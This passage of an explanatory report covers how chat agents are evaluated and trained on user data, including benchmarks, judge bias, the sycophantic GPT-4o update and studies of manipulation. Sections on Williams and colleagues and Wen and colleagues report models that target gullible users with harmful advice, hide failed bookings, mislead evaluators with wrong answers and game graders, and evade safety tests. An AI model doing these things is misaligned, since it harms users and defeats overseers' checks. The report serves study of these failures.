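|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | A constant supply from visitors | Visitors choose between two anonymous replies | Consists of people's own choices |
| Arena-Hard, first version | 500 | A judge compares each reply with GPT-4's | Rank correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena, over 20 models |
| WildBench, second version | 1,024 | A judge with a checklist grades replies or compares them with those of three models | Correlation of 0.94 (grades) or 0.98 (comparisons) with Chatbot Arena, over 14 models |
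| WildChat UserEval | The last five conversations of 100 users | A judge with a persona compares each reply with ChatGPT's logged one | Not measured on the same pairs of replies |

### Blind votes on Chatbot Arena

Designers of automatic tests usually check them against Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), which UC Berkeley researchers launched in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. Voters judge replies to their own requests, so they know what they wanted, unlike the contractors who judged InstructGPT.

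The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and reports ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that a voter prefers the first is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

On hard English requests in May 2024, GPT-4o had a rating of 1293 and GPT-4 Turbo had 1251, which means voters would choose GPT-4o about 56 percent of the time. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64 percent.

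A vote records which reply a visitor liked after reading it, and the visitor may not notice a false claim. Liu and colleagues point out that visitors who come to test models send shorter requests than WildChat's users do, and that their requests are more often poorly defined. Ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the models. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* attributes some changes to shifts in user preferences and to a new interface.

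### How Arena-Hard selects its requests

Li and colleagues wanted an automatic test that would predict the Arena's ranking for about $20 per model. They started with 200,000 Arena requests, removed duplicates, non-English requests and multi-turn conversations, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each request a point for each of seven qualities it had, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. The researchers discarded requests with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. They chose 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two requests from each.

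Each model answers all 500 requests. A judge writes its own answer first, then compares the model's reply with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this twice, swapping the order of the replies, because judges may favour whichever comes first.

Li and colleagues also used a stricter measure than rank correlation. A pair of models scores 1 if both rankings place the same model ahead with confidence, −1 if they place different models ahead with confidence, and 0 if either ranking doesn't separate the two with confidence. Arena-Hard averaged 0.91 and MT-Bench 0.27.

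Selecting hard requests was essential. When the researchers applied this selection to WildChat, a test of 250 selected requests had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the Arena, compared with 0.46 for 250 random requests. A representative sample of everyday use is therefore a weak test of which model is better, probably because many requests are too easy or too vague.

But selecting hard requests leaves out much of what people use chat agents for. According to Lin and colleagues, over 57 percent of Arena-Hard is coding and debugging. Topics such as flirtatious texting scored low in the selection. Meta's heart-trained agent gained most of its extra hearts in similar areas, such as relationship support and companionship. An agent's behavior in those conversations could change a great deal without affecting its Arena-Hard score.

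The second version partly addresses this. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, it has 500 new hard requests and 250 creative writing requests, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

### WildBench and its checklists

Lin and colleagues removed toxic, non-English and near-duplicate requests from WildChat, and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three language models rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped any that all three rated easy. They then sampled 1,500 tasks, keeping roughly WildChat's mix, and human reviewers reduced these to 1,024.

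GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. For the G20 essay, the questions include whether it exceeds 1,200 words and whether it has the Indian references. GPT-4 Turbo then uses the checklist to grade each reply from 1 to 10. In a separate measure, it compares the reply with replies from three models of different strengths. A reply earns 1 point if it is much better, 0.5 if slightly better and 0 for a tie, and loses the same amounts if it is worse.

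WildBench emphasises correlations with the Arena of 0.98 for its comparisons and 0.95 for its grades, ahead of 0.89 for AlpacaEval adjusted for length. These figures cover only the six best models, so a 95 percent confidence interval around 0.95 runs from about 0.6 to above 0.99, and the lead over AlpacaEval is uncertain. Over all 14 models, AlpacaEval's correlation (0.95) was slightly higher than that of WildBench's grades (0.94). The checklists raised the correlation slightly, from 0.905 to 0.925, in a separate test.

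A judge can rank models correctly even if it is often wrong about individual replies. Suppose users prefer model A's reply to model B's 60 percent of the time, and the judge agrees with the user in 70 percent of cases, whichever model the user prefers. Model A will then win 54 percent of the judge's comparisons, and over 1,000 requests it will come out ahead about 99 percent of the time. But if a developer used the same judge to make preference pairs, 30 percent of them would mark the wrong reply as preferred. Averaging over many requests cancels only random errors, so a judge that consistently favours long replies can still rank models wrongly.

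### WildChat UserEval and its persona judge

Unlike Arena-Hard and WildBench, which treat all users alike, WildChat UserEval measures how well replies suit particular people. Jin and colleagues used it to test their rewrites and persona-based rewards. The judge, OpenAI's o3, first writes a persona from each user's earlier conversations. For every user message in the held-out conversations, it then chooses between the tested model's reply and ChatGPT's, and it cannot declare a tie.

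A hundred users is a small sample. If the true win rate varies between users with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a margin of error of about 4 points, even with many messages per user. Estimates of the difference between two models tested on the same users are likely to be more precise.

The study with ten human raters doesn't measure how often o3 and people agree, because the raters compared the trained models with the untrained Llama, not with ChatGPT. The logs could be used as another check, because some users praised or criticised ChatGPT's replies in the held-out conversations. A judge that can stand in for a user should be able to predict those reactions, but Jin and colleagues did not report whether o3 could.

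### Why a new agent can't replay an old conversation

Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe and the logged agent suggests chicken satay. The user writes back that their son is allergic to peanuts and asks for a substitute. If a new agent suggests soup, or asks about allergies first, the user's logged reply no longer fits.

In mathematical terms, let $u_t$ be the user's messages, $a_t$ the agent's replies and $c_t$ the conversation up to that point. The probability of a whole conversation is

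$$\prod_t P_{\text{user}}(u_{t+1} \mid c_t)\; P_{\text{agent}}(a_{t+1} \mid c_t, u_{t+1})$$

Changing the agent changes $c_t$, and with it what the user is likely to write next, but a replay keeps the old messages. Statisticians sometimes deal with such problems by giving more weight to logged cases that the new agent would also have produced. This doesn't work for long replies. If the new agent is 10 percent less likely than the old one to write each token of a 200-token reply, it is more than a billion times less likely to write the whole reply.

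WildBench and UserEval avoid the problem by keeping the conversation history fixed and scoring one reply at a time. This treats every model equally, but it gives no credit to an agent that would have asked about allergies in the first place. It also misses small errors that add up over a conversation.

In later turns, ChatGPT's logged reply may also have an advantage because it continues ChatGPT's own earlier replies. The UserEval results are mixed on this. The model trained on rewrites beat ChatGPT in 57.0 percent of comparisons on first messages and 49.9 percent on later ones, but the model trained with persona-based rewards won 50.3 and 51.7 percent.

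### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays the user's part, so it can respond to whatever a new agent writes. Researchers have usually prompted a chat model to act like a user, but such simulators often behave differently from real people. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google and Georgia Tech instead trained simulators to predict the user's messages in about 130,000 WildChat conversations.

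Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden evaluation of the agent's last reply, including a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a reaction of critique, praise or neutral. WildChat contains no such evaluations, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the logs. It labelled 14 percent of the reactions as critiques and 1.3 percent as praise.

The table compares these simulators with prompted ones. The first measure combines ten writing statistics, where 1 is a perfect match with real users. The second (F1, out of 100) combines precision and recall for whether the simulator complains where the real user did. The third uses 909 separate conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, in which people rated the agent themselves.

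| Simulator | Similarity to users' writing | Complaints where users complained | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, prompted | 0.59 | 57.3 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained | 0.76 | 69.3 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 0.51 | 67.1 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained | 0.86 | 73.0 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 0.51 | 72.4 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained | 0.85 | 69.9 | 0.38 |

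Training made the simulators write much more like users. It didn't improve the timing of the largest model's complaints, contrary to Naous and colleagues' claim. The ratings remain a weak substitute for real ones, since a correlation of 0.40 means that the simulator accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in how users ranked their conversations. The study also doesn't test whether the simulator would rank several agents in the same order as real users, which matters most when choosing an agent to release. Meta ran a similar check when it compared its heart model's predictions with ten live A/B tests.

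Simulators can also supply rewards for training. The researchers had a small Qwen model converse with different simulators and trained it with GRPO. The share of WildBench checklist requirements its replies met rose from 28.8 percent before training to 39.8 percent with a prompted simulator and an external judge, and to 41.4 percent with the trained simulator's own ratings. Most of the gain therefore came from the training in general, and the trained simulator added only 1.6 points. Its clearest advantage was that using its own ratings required less than half the computing power of using an external judge.

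The hidden evaluations were supposed to cover only faults a user could notice. This restriction makes the simulator more realistic, but an agent trained on its ratings may also learn that a convincing wrong answer is rated as highly as a correct one.

### Judges' taste for length and style

Li and colleagues showed how easily style can affect a judge. They gave Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about how to write and compared its Arena-Hard scores.

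| Instruction to the same model | Ordinary score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more Markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Use no Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for more detail added nine points. Style control removes this advantage by adding the difference in style to the Bradley-Terry model. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the length and formatting of the two replies, it becomes

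$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r_1 - r_2 + w \cdot (s_1 - s_2)\big)$$

The model estimates the weights $w$ from the judge's verdicts, and the ranking uses only $r$. In this experiment, none of the instructions raised the corrected score, but extra Markdown lowered it by almost seven points. The correction may therefore penalise formatting that helps the reader.

WildBench has a simpler rule that counts a slight win as a tie if the winning reply is more than 500 characters longer. This raised the correlation with the Arena only from 0.973 to 0.976. Arena voters may share the judge's preference for long replies, so a high correlation doesn't rule out that bias in the judge.

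The choice of judge can matter too. Arena-Hard scored 0.91 on the stricter measure of agreement with the Arena when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 0.67 when Claude 3 Opus was. GPT-4 Turbo also ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than voters did, and Anthropic's lower. Combining its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that different judges produced very similar results on WildBench, perhaps because the checklists made the verdicts less subjective.

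A model's bias is harder to detect when developers use that model for both training and testing. In the simulator study, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the training data, judged whether the simulators complained at the right points and graded the trained agents. If Gemini mistakes a neutral question for a complaint, a simulator that learns the same mistake will score better. Only the 909 conversations with real ratings provide an independent check. Developers can reduce the problem by testing with a judge model from another company and having people review a sample of its verdicts.

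### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

A high Arena ranking attracts press coverage and customers, so companies have a reason to optimise for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

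Choosing the highest-rated of many versions inflates the score even if all of them are equally good. If 27 identical models each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would remove this error, but not the advantage of having picked the version whose style voters liked most.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several figures. The operators say the claim that private testing can add more than 100 points came from a plot unrelated to Chatbot Arena. They also dispute the claim that open-source models make up only 8.8 percent of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9 percent. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9 percent of the data, and that less open models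 with public weights received another 29.7 percent. The total, 38.6 percent, is close to the operators' figure.

The operators also said they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected, rightly it seems, that this doesn't address the main problem, because a company can still choose which version to release after seeing private scores. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting private tests to about three versions at a time. According to The Decoder, the operators were considering some of the study's recommendations, including choosing more fairly which models users see.

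### Keeping test users and requests out of training

A model that has trained on a test request may answer it well from memory. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues arranged for WildChat's publishers to withhold the WildBench tasks from the public dataset. But a model can gain an advantage without seeing the exact questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Some of this gain may be real improvement at answering such requests, but a competing model without access to Arena data would look worse than it is.

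A developer who trains on logs can prevent much of this by dividing them by both user and date. Suppose the developer sets aside 20 percent of users for testing, and 25 percent of all conversations took place after a cut-off date. If users are equally active before and after that date, the logs divide as follows.

| | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Training users | Training data (60%) | Test of new requests from familiar users (20%) |
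| Test users | History for writing personas (15%) | Test of new requests from new users (5%) |

The last group is the main test. Comparing it with the group above shows how much the model depends on having trained on the same people. Jin and colleagues trained on 80 percent of WildChat and kept the rest for evaluation, but they don't say whether they split the data by user. If they didn't, some of the 100 test users may also have contributed training data.

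A conversation's date matters because topics, users' expectations and the logged agent all change over time. A random split mixes old and new conversations, so it can't measure how well a model will handle next month's requests. In WildChat, dividing by user is only approximate, since one person may appear under several IP addresses. People also copy prompts from one another. For example, 531 users sent the same jailbreak. Developers therefore need to remove test requests that closely match anything in the training data, even if a different user sent them.

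## Flattery and manipulation from training on user approval

Users reward replies that please them in the moment. These replies are usually helpful too, because people like code that runs and recipes that work. But when the helpful reply is unwelcome, as it may be when someone asks whether they were right to walk out on a friend, a policy trained on approval gets more reward for pleasing the user than for helping. This happens even if neither the developer nor the user wants flattery.

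### How much weight on approval is too much

Suppose a user shares the first chapter of a novel and asks whether it is ready for publishers. A candid reply explains that the opening drags, and a flattering one calls the chapter ready to send. The developer's main reward model, which is meant to measure quality, scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A model of user approval scores them 0.3 and 0.9. The developer adds the two scores, giving approval a weight of $w$:

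$$R = R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{approval}}$$

The candid reply gets $0.8 + 0.3w$ and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.9w$, so the ranking flips once $w$ exceeds one third.

The policy changes well before that point. If the reference model flatters in 10 percent of cases and is candid in the rest, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the $e^{R/\beta}$ rule for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives these results:

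| Weight on approval | Reward for candid reply | Reward for flattering reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 4.8% |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 23% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 86% |

At a weight of 0.2, flattery is three times as common as without the approval reward, although the candid reply still scores higher. The threshold also depends on how well the main reward model detects flattery. If it scored the candid reply 0.70 and the flattering one 0.65, a weight of about 0.08 would be enough to rank the flattering reply higher.

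Experiments suggest that people approve more of models that flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants trusted the sycophantic models more, and after brief conversations with these models they were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict.

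Some users notice and dislike flattery. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a few stop conversing with the agent and use it only for practical tasks. If they stop without complaining, the remaining feedback on conversations comes disproportionately from people who like being flattered.

The harm can go beyond bad advice. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise for users' well-being, warns that a model rewarded for affirmation learns to confuse emotional support with endorsement. It cites reports of users frightened by their own strange beliefs, which the agent kept affirming without offering mundane explanations.

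### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Two days later, OpenAI responded by changing the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

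The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

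This explanation fits the example above, in which a weaker main reward and a heavier weight on approval have the same effect. But OpenAI did not give the weights or describe an experiment that removed only the ratings reward. OpenAI's shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of the company's training, so the change was probably in how the reward used them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* states more firmly that OpenAI put more weight on user satisfaction and optimised for immediate gratification, but the evidence it quotes is OpenAI's hedged account.

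Before release, offline evaluations looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off but didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on the thumbs ratings whether or not it has become more useful.

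OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. In its shorter account, it said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Later reporting suggests that return visits also influenced the decision to release the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but others overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept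 coming back.

The reporters also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These cases don't show that training on approval caused the crises. Company leaders were already receiving worrying messages from users in March, so the April update cannot explain all of them.

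OpenAI continued to learn from users. *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a router that chooses which model answers each request. The router is trained continuously on signals such as when users switch models, which replies they prefer, and measured correctness. In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour, and adds new tests, including for emotional reliance. It remains unclear how much weight OpenAI gives to return visits in its A/B tests. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum essay, argues that they probably count more than helpfulness because they are easier to measure and more closely tied to earnings, but this is a guess.

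### What models learned from simulated users

The GPT-4o episode involved many changes at once, which makes the effect of training on user approval hard to isolate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this effect directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models on the approval of simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
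|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the risks |
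| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The main model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to be safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad rather than from preference pairs. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round.

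Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model calls her plan clever and advises her on how to avoid getting caught. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which Williams and colleagues considered unrealistic for therapy-style conversations. They therefore repeated that experiment with a mixture of susceptible and non-susceptible users. Each user came with a short profile, like the notes an agent with a memory feature might keep. The profiles of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful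 wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Follow-up experiments, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, showed that the model could learn to target susceptible users without a label such as "gullible". It learned even faster when they differed only in preferring red to blue. When the opening messages and profiles didn't distinguish the two groups, the model relied on how the user responded and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with others.

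A model trained on user approval earns the most reward by encouraging only the users who respond well to it, because users who want honest advice would disapprove. This targeting makes personalisation risky, because personas and memory give an agent the information it needs to exploit some users.

### Why standard tests and filters missed it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two public sycophancy tests and one test for toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the user suggests an answer to a quiz question, and in the other, the user asks for feedback on work they claim to like or dislike. Scores often barely changed, even when all the users in training were susceptible. When 2 percent were susceptible, the trained models scored the same as the original model. The quiz questions contain none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

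Reading ordinary conversations might not reveal it either. If 2 percent of conversations are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 13 percent chance of containing none. A reviewer who finds one or two may take them for isolated mistakes.

The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing public safety data into training. This did little to reduce harm in therapy-style conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75 percent of the mix. But it improved scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

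They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In therapy-style conversations, filtering removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

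In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. GPT-4o-mini struggled to recognise this as deception, even though its instructions stated that users could not see the error and included hiding an error as an example of deception.

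One model trained in the therapy setting wrote out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often accepted deceiving them for their supposed benefit. The researchers had not trained it on written reasoning, and they caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

Experiments with simulated users can show that a training method will exploit a weakness in feedback if one exists, but not how many real users have that weakness. Williams and colleagues built the weakness into their simulated users and acknowledge that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. Their procedure also gave the model a clearer signal than a live product would, because every conversation received a detailed rating before any were selected for training.

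Evidence from real users has since supported some of the concerns about training on user approval. People trust flattering models more, Meta's agent trained on users' heart reactions learned to say "bye" too often, and users in OpenAI's A/B test liked a model that the company withdrew days after its release. None of this evidence shows an agent singling out susceptible users. Detecting that in a live product would require comparing how the agent treats different groups, because averages over all users would hide it.

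### Persuading people of wrong answers

Models can also win undeserved approval without flattering users. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming.

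For the passage questions, one version learned from a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar answers, and another from one fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human ratings to learn from, so the researchers imitated human checking by rewarding code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests.

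Paid evaluators then judged answers without knowing whether each came from a model before or after training. They had 3 minutes per passage question and 10 minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, people's judgements of answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
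| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved. On the passage questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's full tests and the original model's passed 58.3 percent, but only the trained model's program passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

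In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. The resulting models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flaws in the reward probably caused the problem.

The time limits made it easier to mislead people. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. But users of chat agents often check even less. A method for finding signs of deception inside a model had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

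The models in this study are small and old, but larger ones have shown related problems. The GPT-5 system card acknowledges that models can learn to trick graders during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it had not completed.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Developers could ask for ratings later. If the user with the novel rated the reply after ten publishers had rejected the chapter, they might score a candid reply higher. OpenAI's promise to emphasise long-term satisfaction reflects this idea, but the company didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction. Return visits would be a poor substitute, since they were part of the case for releasing the flattering GPT-4o.

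Delay doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Williams and colleagues' risky-advice setting, users gave higher ratings after acting on harmful advice because their experience had been good so far. A user convinced by flattery may also stay satisfied for years. Asking people to reconsider a reply after seeing evidence against it might work better than just waiting, but it would take more of their time.

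Developers can also replace the weighted sum with a constraint, as Han and colleagues proposed for hearts. In the novel example, requiring a main reward of at least 0.75 would rule out the flattering reply no matter how much the user liked it.

Work on related problems offers some evidence that constraints help. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within the limits of its safety policy, instead of either answering fully or refusing. The company reports that this made replies safer and more helpful than training the model to refuse. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large open model to follow many instructions at once. Rewarding a reply only if it met every requirement worked better than averaging the scores for each one. Neither experiment concerned flattery, and a constraint fails if the main reward model does not give flattering replies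 lower scores.

Rewarding honesty separately has more direct support. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score in training. On conversations chosen to provoke sycophancy, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests of real use, sycophantic replies became 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. These are OpenAI's own preliminary figures. If it used the same grader for training and testing, the model may have improved partly by learning to avoid what that grader recognises.

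OpenAI also gave GPT-5's reasoning model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. When web browsing tools were broken, 11 percent of its replies were deceptive, compared with 61 percent of o3's. On coding tasks, the shares were 17 percent and 47 percent.

Reflection taught Beam to admit ignorance with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model has more than an even chance of being right. Before this training, when the model reasoned at length, it gave wrong answers to 41 percent of the test questions that it declined when it reasoned briefly. After the training, the share was 12 percent. An earlier version of the reward also depended on how confident the answer sounded, and the model learned to exploit the judge through its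 wording. The method works well for questions with known answers, but there is no known answer to check against when a user asks whether a chapter is ready for publishers.

A more targeted remedy is to penalise tricks the developer has already noticed. After training on tasks with a simulated user who often left out information, Beam began asking unnecessary follow-up questions in other conversations. Reflection added two graders to its preference reward. One penalised unnecessary content, such as self-praise and needless questions, and the other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. The company based the penalties on how often each type of flag from the graders agreed with human labels.

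The graders' scores multiply the preference reward, so a well-liked reply can still end up with a lower reward than a less-liked one. For example, a reply with a preference score of 0.9 drops to 0.45 if a grader halves it, below a plain reply that scores 0.6 with no penalty. Reflection reports that the graders reduced the unwanted questions but doesn't give the size of the reduction.

Such graders can only catch tricks that someone has described, so Reflection also collected new human judgements every two weeks. Annotators compared replies from the latest version of Beam with those of other models on 200 to 300 prompts. They also rated each reply on nine qualities, including tone, and could lower the tone rating for sycophancy.

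At first, annotators' overall preferences depended mainly on whether a reply covered everything in the request. Later in development, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. Their tastes may not have changed, because once nearly every reply covers the request, annotators have to choose between replies on other grounds. A reward model fitted only to the early judgements would have kept rewarding coverage, and the policy might have learned to pad its replies.

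In Reflection's first attempt at this training, the policy improved early and then collapsed as it exploited the reward model. The final version used stronger judges, harder comparison replies and fixes for known exploits, and it kept improving throughout. Reflection's automatic test predicted that people would prefer Beam to GLM 5.2, a rival open model, 56.5 percent of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3 percent of the time. This agreement is good evidence that the judge had not drifted from the annotators' preferences by the end of training. It doesn't show how much the graders or the new labels contributed, because Reflection changed several things at once.

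Fresh judgements also have the weakness Wen and colleagues demonstrated, because an annotator who believes a wrong answer will rate it highly. Developers can check for this by including questions with known answers and tracking how often annotators approve of wrong replies. If approval rises while accuracy stays the same, the policy is probably learning to persuade.

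## Human-likeness as a training target

Training on approval can also make a chat agent sound more like a person. This happens by accident when raters or users favour warm, personal or casual replies, as Meta's users did when they gave hearts to cheerful ones. Some developers deliberately train for human-likeness by having a judge reward replies that pass as human. Either way, the agent may invent personal experiences, such as what it did at the weekend, and it is not clear that most users want that.

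### Measuring human-like language

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, built a score called HumT, which compares how well a text fits a human speaker and a non-human one. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of the text and have GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, calculate the probability of each combination. For a text $s$, the score is

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

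If the two human versions together are four times as probable as the "It said" version, the score is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. "Hello!" scores above zero, and computer code scores below zero. Four students who knew the project labelled texts as human-like or not. They agreed with one another fairly well, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores on average. High-scoring texts have more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language, while low-scoring texts have longer words and a more analytical style.

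HumT scores only the first 300 characters of a text, so an invented childhood mentioned later doesn't affect the score. It also reduces tone to one number, which can't distinguish a harmless "I think so" from a false claim to have grown up in Leeds.

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) counts 14 specific behaviours instead, grouped into claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states such as feelings, and attempts to build a relationship with the user. A language model plays the user for five turns, and three LLM judges look for each behaviour in the agent's messages. A behaviour is recorded if two of the three find it, except for the use of "I" and similar pronouns, which a program counts.

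To check that these behaviours affect people, the researchers had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version was prompted to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. Participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This supports the count as a whole, but the experiment doesn't show which behaviours made the difference, because the two versions differed in every category.

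The most direct measure of human-likeness is a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine's words from a person's. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones and Bergen in which people could not distinguish GPT-4 from a human. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models that imitate individual users. The 360 participants read some of a user's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, then chose the one they thought the user had written. The table shows how often they chose the model's message.

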